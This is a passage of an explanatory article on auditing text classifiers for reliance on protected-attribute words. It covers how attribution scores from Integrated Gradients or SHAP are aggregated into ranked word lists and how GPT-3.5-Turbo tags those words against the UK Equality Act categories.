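# Auditing text classifiers for protected attributes with explanation words and a language model

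## What it means for a text classifier to rely on a protected attribute

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic" for website comments, or "nurse" and "surgeon" for professional biographies. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one toxicity classifier gave to a few short texts. The classifier gave "I like this city! There are many black people!" a 0.53 probability of being toxic, which was enough for the toxic label. A text in favour of a bill on homosexual marriage scored 0.62, and "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged" scored 0.88. None of these texts is rude to anybody. A text that swears at the city scored 0.99.

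Greco and colleagues computed how much each word had contributed to the scores and found that "black", "homosexual" and "gay" were among the words that had pushed the texts towards the toxic class. Each of these words refers to a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. One way to check a whole classifier for reliance on protected attributes is to compute which words drive its predictions over many texts, rank those words for each class, and have a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) mark the ones that refer to a protected attribute. This procedure is called a word-list audit, and NLPGuard is the fullest published version of it.

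Whether a word counts as protected depends on which attributes are protected. NLPGuard takes its categories from the United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010*, which protects nine characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, religion or belief, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership.

The statutory definitions do not always match everyday use. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so "Canadian" belongs under race. Religion includes having no religion, so "atheist" belongs there. Marriage and civil partnership covers people who are married or in a civil partnership but not single people, so a strict reader would leave out "bachelor". The Act governs how people are treated, and Greco and colleagues extended its headings to sorting words.

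### Where the association comes from

A classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It then uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold above which the label applies. Developers train the classifier on texts that people have already labelled, and it learns whatever regularities help to reproduce the labels, without anyone writing a rule about a word such as "gay".

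Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to those examples. They had trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were labeled toxic. For "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% overall, the same calculation gives about 11%, slightly above the average.

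So a classifier that relies on the word "gay" has learned a real pattern in its training data, but wrongly applies it to people who use the word without malice. Neural networks can in principle learn to distinguish malicious from harmless uses by context. Dixon and colleagues explain that the data had too few harmless examples for training to penalise the shortcut. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, treat the same skew as a form of selection bias, because the texts that were collected and labelled are not a fair sample of how people use these words.

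Newer models still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services too often flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and they missed hateful messages that used coded language without naming a group.

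### Why text is harder to audit than a table

A bank that predicts loan defaults from a table of applicants can delete the "sex" column so that its model can't read an applicant's sex directly. A text has no such column. It can contain words that name a protected attribute, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and proxy words, which don't name the attribute but let a model infer it. Greco and colleagues give "headscarf" as a proxy for religion, and Cheng and Mackey (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, point to the mention of a women's college or a fraternity in a biography.

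In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much information about gender remains in a text after the obvious words are deleted. They gathered 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They then trained models to guess each person's gender from the remaining text, using a sample balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. After plotting every word's correlation with gender, the researchers concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

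The words that helped most with the guess were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues call these proxies because a biography can mention women without being about one, although "women" plainly names a sex. The distinction between proxies and job-related words is also blurred, because a proxy can be evidence about the job as well as the person. Cheng and Mackey found that "computer" was weakly associated with men's biographies, but they see nothing discriminatory in a classifier that uses it to recognise software engineers.

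Text raises two further difficulties that tabular data does not. First, a column in a table records the applicant's own sex, but an identity word in a comment may describe the writer, the person under attack or nobody in particular. Dixon and colleagues usually had no information about who wrote or read the comments, so they defined bias by the groups that a text mentions. Second, many identity words have other meanings. "Black", "white", "straight" and "blind" all occur in texts that have nothing to do with race, sexual orientation or disability. Dixon and colleagues left this problem to future work.

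### Three standards of fairness

NLPGuard is based on fairness through unawareness, the standard that a system is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. For text, Greco and colleagues take this to mean that a classifier should not use words associated with protected characteristics in its decisions unless necessary. This exception could be large. The classifier they audited, from the Detoxify software library, also scores texts for "identity attack", and it is hard to see how any program could recognise an attack on a group while ignoring every word for that group.

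A different standard compares mistakes. Under equal error rates, a classifier is fair if it is wrong equally often, and in the same direction, for every group. For toxicity this means looking at the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that get the toxic label, and the false negative rate, the share of toxic texts that escape it. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", filled them with identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences, and summed the gaps between each term's rate and the overall rate:

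false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, over all terms t

A value of zero would mean that harmless sentences are equally likely to be misclassified whichever group they mention. However, template sentences are artificial, and the result depends on the chosen threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) addressed both problems by using 450,000 comments annotated for the identities they mention and measures that need no threshold.

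In hiring, missed candidates are the more telling error. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers, using text that included names and pronouns, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have started with a pool even more male than the profession.

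The remaining standard works on one text at a time. A counterfactual swap replaces the identity words in a text with those of another group, and the classifier is fair if its prediction stays the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their definition requires that

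|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every swapped version x′, where f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. Some swaps ought to change the answer, however. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, and Garg and colleagues warn that forcing equal scores on such pairs could harm the more vulnerable group. Nor does a swap show how the classifier would treat a person of the other sex, whose biography would probably differ in more than its pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues are explicit about this limit. In their own test, swapping the gender words and removing first names changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the type of classifier.

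A classifier can meet one of these standards and fail another. Garg and colleagues imagine two identity words that never occur in the same contexts. A model could be right on every real text, and so have equal error rates, but still change its answer whenever someone swaps the words, because the swapped texts never appear in the data. In the biographies, unawareness did not make error rates equal. Deleting names and pronouns shrank the gaps between men and women, but for some occupations they remained very large. A classifier can also use gender information without producing a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network still gave weight to the word "women" in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well.

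Improving a classifier by one standard can make it worse by another. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied a hate speech classifier built on BERT, a neural network that developers train on unlabelled text and then adapt to a task. They added copies of the training texts with the identity words swapped. The average change in score under a racial swap fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the disparity in false positive rates between texts about black people and texts about white people rose from 0.50 points to 5.88. They also tried five other remedies on the same classifier, and none of the six reduced bias consistently across all the measures.

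### Fixed lists and linear weights

To test whether a classifier relies on identity words, or to swap them, an auditor needs to know which words to look at. Dixon and colleagues compiled a list of 51 identity terms by hand, and Garg and colleagues used 50 of them for their swaps. The method of Zhang and colleagues also needs a list fixed in advance. A handmade list is easy to make and inspect, but its coverage is limited. The terms in Dixon and colleagues' charts include many for race, religion and sexual orientation, three for disability ("blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed"), and none for marriage or pregnancy. *NLPGuard* reports that a dictionary of this kind picked out only 9 of the 400 words that most strongly influenced a toxicity classifier. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) criticizes earlier research on swaps for barely covering disability and religion,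 and for testing its methods on short texts or on texts with a single sensitive word.

A fixed list also goes out of date as usage changes. New slurs appear, and the groups they target reclaim some of them. Dixon and colleagues themselves hoped to remove the human step of choosing the terms. Badjatiya and colleagues (2020), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, partly automated it. Besides using a manual list, they searched for words that occur much more often in one class than another, and for words with a skewed distribution of predicted class probabilities. Such searches can find words that nobody thought of, but they can also return ordinary swear words, so somebody still has to decide which results concern a protected attribute.

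With a linear classifier, one can see which words matter by looking at the model's weights, without a search. Logistic regression, the usual example, gives every word in its vocabulary one weight per class, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum into a probability. Adding a word with a positive weight makes the class more likely, and a larger weight has a stronger effect. Cheng and Mackey used such weights to compare occupation classifiers, looking for words that mattered both for predicting the occupation and in a separate model that predicted gender. For the occupations with the most uneven gender balance, such as surgeon and nurse, one comparison found "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband".

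This approach has three limits. The second model needed biographies labelled by gender. Pronouns supply those labels, but few texts mark religion or disability as conveniently. The weights also describe each word's influence separately, so they can miss effects that depend on two words appearing together. The most serious limit is that newer classifiers have no such weights. In BERT, a word's representation depends on the words around it, so "black" may push one sentence towards the toxic class and have no effect on another. An auditor has to estimate the word's effect in each text and then find a way to combine the estimates.

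### Two views of what to audit

Greco and colleagues think an audit should examine what a classifier bases its decisions on. In their view, comparing performance across groups does not address the classifier's reliance on protected attributes. The rival view is that an audit should test how the classifier affects people, such as whose comments it removes or whose profession it gets wrong. Dixon and colleagues give a reason to distinguish a classifier's reliance on an attribute from its effects on people. If a website deletes every comment above some toxicity score, a classifier that gives higher scores to comments containing "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If the site only uses the scores to group comments for review, and publishes them all in one batch, the same classifier may not harm the commenters.

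The two sides disagree about three things. The first is whether the scores that explanation methods assign to words are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier computed. The second is whether a language model can tag the words as reliably as people do. The third is what the number of tagged words measures, since a classifier can have many identity words on its list even if those words cause it to mislabel few texts.

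## How explanation scores become a ranked list of words for each class

A word-list audit starts with a trained classifier and a collection of texts. The texts don't need labels, because the audit concerns the classifier's predictions, right or wrong. Greco and colleagues ran their toxicity classifier on 153,164 Wikipedia comments, and it labelled 36,148 of them toxic. For each word in the toxic comments, they computed an attribution score, which measures how much the word pushed that comment towards the toxic class. They then combined each word's scores across all the comments into a global word score, sorted the words by it and kept the top 400 as the ranked list that a language model later tags.

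Each step involves a choice that can change which words are listed, and therefore the flagged share. The flagged share is the proportion of listed words that refer to a protected attribute.

### Which texts to explain

The auditor makes a separate list for each class of interest, using only the texts that the classifier assigned to that class. For a sentiment classifier, Greco and colleagues explained the negative and positive texts separately and left out the neutral ones. For occupations, they trained one yes-or-no classifier per occupation. The nurse classifier picked out 4,071 of about 98,300 biographies, and only those contributed to the list for "nurse".

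Selecting texts by predicted class includes the classifier's false positives, which is useful for an audit. A harmless comment that the classifier labelled toxic because of the word "gay" adds to the evidence about that word. However, the selection leaves out comments that score just below the threshold. If "gay" raises a harmless comment's score from 0.05 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the comment is not among the toxic texts, so the word's effect on it isn't counted.

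### Integrated Gradients

A neural network represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The gradient for one of these numbers is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Scoring words by their gradients, much as one reads the weights of a linear classifier, can miss important words. Once a classifier gives one class a probability near 1, small changes to the embeddings hardly affect the output, so even the words that raised the probability can have gradients near zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input x. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get a score of zero even though the output depends only on x.

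Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the classifier's output for the class, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the i-th numbers in each. The gradient for xᵢ is ∂F/∂xᵢ, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is 0.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

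For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline whose embeddings are all zero. A program approximates the integral by computing gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. Each token's embedding has several hundred numbers, and each number gets its own score. The software library ferret, which Greco and colleagues used for Integrated Gradients, adds up each token's scores from gradient methods to give one score per token.

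The scores in a text add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. A word with a negative score pushed the text away from the class. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to almost the whole prediction. Other possible baselines include filler tokens and a neutral text. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP*, the choice of baseline substantially affects the scores, and finding a good one often takes extensive experimentation.

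### Shapley values and SHAP

The main alternative is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a formula from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the winnings are the output:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], over all sets S of words without word i

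In this formula, φᵢ is the score of word i, n is the number of words in the text, |S| is the number of words in the set S, and f(S) is the classifier's output for only the words in S. The last bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. The fraction weights this change by the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. So the score is the average change from adding word i, taken over every order in which the words can be added.

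As an invented example, suppose the classifier gives an empty text a 0.1 probability of being toxic, "you" 0.2, "idiot" 0.7, and "you idiot" 0.9. "Idiot" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.65. "You" adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one.

Two words require four evaluations of the classifier. Each further word doubles that number, so a text of twenty words requires more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the scores from a sample of the sets of words, and Greco and colleagues set a limit of 3,000 evaluations per text.

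f(S) is also hard to define, because most classifiers can't read a text with some of its words unknown. Lundberg and Lee define it as the classifier's expected output given the known words. To compute this, they usually assume that the words are independent of each other, which is not true of words in a sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such partial inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data, could distort the scores.

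Each method has a mathematical argument in its favour. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing word gets zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed a kind of uniqueness for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims, and gives four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients meets.

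An auditor can't choose a method from these proofs alone, because each proof starts from different conditions and the methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from start to end. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

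### From word pieces to a score for each word

BERT has a limited vocabulary, so it splits less common words into pieces and marks each continuation with "##". "Headscarf" might become "heads", "##car" and "##f". "##car" can't be tagged as a religious word on its own, so the auditor has to rejoin the pieces and give the whole word a single score. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023), a method for comparing language models by topic, adds up the scores of the pieces, which keeps the total for the text the same. Averaging them would give long and unusual words lower scores.

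The toxicity classifier that Greco and colleagues audited ignores capital letters, so "Polish" and "polish" share one entry. Different forms of a word, such as "muslim" and "muslims", count as separate words and can each take a place on the list.

At this point each word has one attribution score for every time it occurs. Greco and colleagues combine these by taking the average:

global word score of w for class c = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

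where a₁ to aₙ are the attribution scores of word w in the texts that the classifier assigned to class c, and n is the number of times w occurs in them. They divide by n so that rare but influential words can also reach the top. NLPGuard's *Explainer API Documentation* lists the defaults of the published software: a minimum frequency of 2 for a word to receive a global score, "##" as the mark of a word piece, and batches of 128 texts. The software also returns a second set of scores that it weights by the predicted probability.

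An invented example shows why the average and the minimum frequency matter. Suppose that a classifier has labelled 1,000 comments toxic and that they contain the following four words:

| Word | Occurrences | Average score | Sum of scores | Rank by sum | Rank by average | Rank by average, minimum frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| idiot | 40 | 0.40 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
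| gay | 25 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| stupidd | 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 | dropped |

Summing each word's scores ranks "the" first because its 2,000 tiny scores add up, although it has almost no effect on the classifier's output for any comment. Averaging the scores moves "the" to the bottom but ranks the typo "stupidd" first because of its high score in a single comment. The frequency floor removes the typo, leaving "idiot" and "gay" at the top.

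A floor of 2 is low, since two people can make the same typo and an average of two scores is still unreliable. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, used a floor of 5 and found that it saved considerable time with negligible loss of quality. In an audit, however, a higher floor could remove words for small religions or uncommon disabilities along with the typos, because these words may occur only three or four times in a corpus.

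### Other ways to combine the scores

Real word lists have the same two problems as the example. Mor and colleagues explained a classifier that separates spam from genuine Amazon toy reviews. The top words for genuine reviews included "not", "but", "it", "the" and "to" when they used a formula that rewards frequency, and "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files" when they used an average with no floor.

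The formula that rewards frequency goes back to LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model around one text at a time. The developers of LIME scored a word by the square root of the sum of its absolute attribution scores:

√( |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| )

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that this assumes that a word matters more if it occurs more often, which is doubtful for "the" or "and". The square root does not help with this, because it makes large sums smaller without changing their order. The words come out ranked exactly as they would by the plain sum of absolute scores.

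Van der Linden and colleagues tried two replacements. One is an average like that of Greco and colleagues, but with absolute scores. The other lowers the score of words that matter for many classes at once. For each word, they compute the square-root score separately for every class and divide by the total, which gives the share p_c of the word's importance that belongs to class c. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly they are spread:

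H = −Σ p_c log p_c, over all classes c

entropy-weighted score = [1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × square-root score

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. If all of a word's importance lies in one class, its entropy is zero and it keeps its full score. The word whose importance is spread most evenly across the classes gets a score of zero. This lowers the rank of "the" without favouring typos, because a word that occurs once already has a low square-root score.

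Entropy weighting lowers a word's score if the word pushes texts towards several classes. This suits a search for words that tell classes apart, but it is a drawback in an audit. For example, "she" might push biographies towards several of 28 occupations, and its score would fall as a result. The weighting also requires scores for every class, so an auditor interested only in toxic comments would have to explain the others as well.

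Mor and colleagues start from a different kind of attribution. A word in a text is an "anchor" if the prediction very probably stays the same when a program replaces other words at random but keeps that one. Let A⁺(w) be the number of times that word w occurs as an anchor in the texts of a class, and A⁻(w) the number of times it occurs there without being one. Then the square-root score is √A⁺(w), and the average is A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w)). Their own score comes from a probabilistic model in which an anchor is genuine with probability α and otherwise mere noise:

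q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w) / ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w) / ΣA⁻

The sums run over all words. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. The word "the" loses points because it makes up a large share of the non-anchors, and a word that occurs once gains little because it makes up a tiny share of the anchors. For spam reviews of home and kitchen goods, which mostly praise the product, this score ranked "great", "love" and "best" at the top.

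Absolute scores raise a separate question. Havaldar and colleagues use them because they want to measure how much a word matters in either direction:

global score of w = C(w) × ( |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| )

Setting the weight C(w) to 1 gives a sum, and setting it to 1/n gives an average, which Greco and colleagues used in their experiments. If "black" has a score of +0.2 in ten comments and −0.2 in ten others, its average absolute score is 0.2, but its ordinary average is 0. Ranking by the absolute average would put "black" on the list for the toxic class, even though on balance it does not push comments towards that class. Ranking by the ordinary average would leave it out and hide that the classifier reacts to the word. The formula they describe has no absolute values, which suits a list meant to show what drives texts into one particular class.

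All these formulas treat a score of 0.2 in one text as equal to a score of 0.2 in another. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt this, because the scores in a text have to add up to roughly its prediction, so the words in a long text get less each. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, avoid the problem by using ranks within each text. They note the phrases with the k highest scores in every text, and then compute for each phrase

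(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_m) / (m + k)

where m is the number of texts in which the phrase is among the top k, and r₁ to r_m are its ranks there. With k = 5, a phrase that ranks first in a single text gets 1/6, or about 0.17. A phrase that ranks first in three texts and second in two gets 4/10, or 0.4. The extra k in the denominator thus penalises rare phrases gradually, where a frequency floor simply removes them.

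Zhao and colleagues also rank phrases of up to three words. In the electronics reviews they analyzed, "no problems" was among the top positive phrases and "the problem" was among the top negative ones. A list of single words would miss this difference, and it would also not distinguish "black people" from "black desk".

### What an average can hide

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four ways of summarising attribution scores, using tabular data rather than text. One of their models used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth among the columns by average absolute score, the measure popular software uses. It ranked second by range, the difference between a column's highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme values. Capital gain had a higher average absolute score than weekly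 working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the three most important columns for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

They then interviewed seven machine learning developers, who saw the usual ranking first and then all four. The developers became less sure of what the model had learned, and five of them talked about using the disagreements between rankings to find errors or new insights. Their most common complaint was that comparing the rankings could take too long.

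Averaging a word's scores over its occurrences can mislead in the same way. Suppose that "black" has a score of 0 in 200 comments about colours and 0.4 in 20 comments about people. The average is below 0.04, so the word might not make the list, even though the classifier penalises the comments that an auditor cares about. Okeson and colleagues also ranked columns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of their scores. "Black" would score 0.4 by that measure, which an auditor could get from the same attribution scores with almost no extra computation.

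### Testing a ranking by deleting words

One way to find out whether a ranking puts the influential words first is to delete the top words and see how much the predictions change. Researchers plot the change against the number of deleted words, and a good ranking gives a curve that rises steeply at first. The usual summary of such a curve is the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. In the version of Mor and colleagues it is

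AOPC = 1/(k + 1) × the average over texts of Σ [ f(d) − f(dᵢ) ], for i = 1 to k

where f(d) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class for text d, and dᵢ is the same text without the top i words on the list. If a text's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when one deletes the top word, and to 0.5 when one also deletes the second, the drops are 0.3 and 0.4. With k = 2 the text contributes 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23.

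The two groups that compared formulas in this way got conflicting results. Van der Linden and colleagues tested one classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative and another that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The square-root score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, while the average and the entropy-weighted score did clearly better. Of those two, the average was slightly ahead on the two-class task, and the entropy-weighted score was ahead on the 20 topics. In Mor and colleagues' tests, the average was the worst of these formulas, and the square-root and entropy-weighted scores did about as well as their own formula.

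A difference in the tests probably explains much of the conflict, though the groups also used different attribution methods. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the same number of words from every text, choosing the words in each text that ranked highest overall. A one-off word at the top of the ranking affects only the text that contains it, and every other text still loses its highest-ranked words. Mor and colleagues deleted only words from a fixed list of 20, so a list full of one-off words left most texts unchanged. Their test is more relevant to a word-list audit, which also uses a fixed list, and it suggests that an average is a poor choice without a minimum word frequency.

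Mor and colleagues also checked their lists by adding words. They attached a short sentence containing a top word to every text of the opposite class and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered accuracy by 60%, while the same sentence with "usual" in place of "small" lowered it by 8%.

### Where to cut the list

To decide how many words to keep, Greco and colleagues removed the top 50 words from the test comments, then the top 100, and so on up to 700. Each time they measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its toxic labels that are correct with the share of toxic comments it finds. F1 fell markedly over roughly the first 250 words. Deletions beyond the top 400 words, about 10% of the list, made less difference, so they cut the list at 400.

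Unlike the rest of the procedure, this method needs some correct labels, which Greco and colleagues had for only 42% of the test comments. An auditor without labels could instead plot the fall in the classifier's probabilities, as in AOPC. Either way, the auditor has to judge by eye where the curve flattens.

A deletion curve also has limits as evidence about the list. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network's output may fall simply because the damaged input is unlike its training data. The curve also measures only the combined effect of deleting the listed words. Most of the fall in F1 could come from swear words, with the identity words contributing little, so the curve cannot show that any particular identity word causes wrong predictions.

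Greco and colleagues used different cutoffs for other tasks. They kept 400 words for company reviews and for each occupation, and the top 5%, or 200 words per class, for sentiment.

### Integrated Gradients against SHAP

Greco and colleagues built the list of toxic words once with each explainer. When they deleted the top words, F1 fell faster at first with the Integrated Gradients list, but the two F1 curves converged at about 400 words. The two 400-word lists shared 307 words (77%).

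Whether a 77% overlap is high depends on how close the scores are near the cutoff, where small differences decide which words make the list. Mor and colleagues found that faster, rougher versions of their method generally shared about 80% of their top words with the full version, often with no loss in the deletion test, and concluded that different words can be equally good choices. By that standard, the two explainers agree about as well as one can expect. But lists that do equally well in a deletion test may contain different numbers of identity words. Each list has 93 words that the other lacks, so the choice of explainer could change the flagged share by up to 23 percentage points. Greco and colleagues tagged only the Integrated Gradients list, so the actual difference is unknown.

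Integrated Gradients was much faster than SHAP. On one graphics processor, it took about 0.2 seconds per text, while SHAP took about 30. At those rates, explaining the 36,148 toxic comments would take about two hours with Integrated Gradients and about twelve and a half days with SHAP. Greco and colleagues used Integrated Gradients from then on. In their audit of the nurse classifier, classifying the 98,300 biographies took 846 seconds, explaining the 4,071 that the classifier assigned to nurses and compiling the word list took 725 seconds, and tagging 400 words took 534 seconds.

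SHAP might not need to be so slow for this purpose. Mor and colleagues reasoned that errors in single texts matter less in a list that combines many texts, so they required less accuracy for each one. This made their method faster and usually improved the final list. An auditor could similarly allow SHAP far fewer than 3,000 evaluations per text, though Greco and colleagues did not test this.

### Choices that change the flagged share

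Some of these choices shift the flagged share in a predictable direction. Summing the scores favours common words, and the most common words that refer to sex are pronouns. In an audit of biographies, a sum would therefore tend to move "she" and "her" up the list, while an average does not reward frequency. Removing stop words, the very common words that many text-processing programs discard, has the opposite effect because standard lists of them include "he", "she" and "her". Mor and colleagues removed stop words because they considered them uninformative, but Greco and colleagues found that the nurse classifier relied on such pronouns, which an auditor who discarded stop words would miss.

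The effect of the cutoff depends on where the identity words fall in the ranking. If the top 100 words for the toxic class are all insults and 90 of the next 300 refer to protected attributes, the flagged share is 0% for a list of 100 words and 22.5% for a list of 400, with the same classifier and the same scores. Flagged shares from the top 5% and the top 10% of words are therefore not directly comparable.

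The list also depends on the corpus, since it can only include words that occur in the texts. With the same classifier and explainer and a cutoff of 400 words, Greco and colleagues counted 93 flagged words for Wikipedia comments and 76 for company reviews. The share of flagged words therefore describes a classifier on a particular collection of texts. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier will behave on a job site should use texts from that site.

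## How a language model is asked to tag the words

Each word on a ranked list needs a tag, either one of the protected categories or "none". People can tag a single list of 400 words in a few hours, but an auditor who compares several classes, or repeats the audit whenever the classifier changes, soon needs thousands of tags. To tag the words, Greco and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in 2023.

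### The three prompts

The tagging uses three prompts, or written instructions to the model. The first lists the nine categories of the Equality Act and defines each. The definitions vary in detail. The one for disability requires "a substantial and long-term adverse effect" on everyday activities, while the one for sex is just "A man or a woman." The second prompt links each category to guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act. GPT-3.5-Turbo can't open web pages when a program calls it directly, so the links probably added little beyond the words in their addresses.

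The third prompt goes out once for each word. It tells the model to choose one of the nine categories, or "None" if no category fits, to rate the reliability of its assessment from 0 to 100, and to explain it. The answer has to fit on one line, with vertical bars between the three parts so that a program can separate them. Greco and colleagues published two of the answers:

| Word | Category | Score | Explanation (shortened) |
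|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | Sexual orientation | 100 | Refers to attraction to people of the same sex |
| headscarf | Religion and belief | 90 | Commonly associated with religion, particularly Islam, where women wear it as a sign of modesty |

A word counts as flagged if its category is anything other than "None", regardless of the score and explanation. Greco and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random, to 0.3. Values up to 0.7 made no major difference. Tagging 400 words took 534 seconds, or about 1.3 seconds per word.

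Greco and colleagues tagged 15,000 words in total, flagged 540 (3.6%) as words for protected attributes, and released the results as a dictionary. On the list of the 400 most toxic words, the flagged share was 23%. Greco and colleagues don't report how they chose the 15,000 words, but if those words were typical of the vocabulary, words for protected attributes would be more than six times as common on the toxic list as elsewhere. The dictionary saves other auditors from tagging the words themselves, but its tags come from a single 2023 model, and they recommend updating it periodically.

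GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, but it is still the default in the published software, according to NLPGuard's *Identifier API Documentation*. The internal function that sends requests has a setting for the model's name, but the method users call accepts only the words and a temperature, so switching to a newer OpenAI model requires a small code change. The software also includes a tagger for Meta's downloadable Llama models, but the documentation gives no results for it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tagging with Llama or a newer model. A newer model would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but many of the difficult cases depend on rules that the prompts don't state, so it could still tag those words differently from how the auditor would.

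### One category or several

Having to choose one category per word doesn't change the flagged share, since any category counts, but it can distort the counts for single categories. "Wife" refers to sex and marriage, and "mother" to sex and maternity. The explanation for "headscarf" mentions women, but the tag records only religion. In their audits of occupation classifiers, Greco and colleagues counted the words for gender separately, and such a count falls if the model tags "wife" as marriage.

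One way to let a word count under more than one attribute is to ask about each attribute separately. In *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a different prompt for each attribute to count how often AI-written descriptions of images mention a person's race, age, gender or body type. With nine categories, this would take nine requests per word, whereas the model could list every category that applies in a single request.

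### Proxy words and slurs

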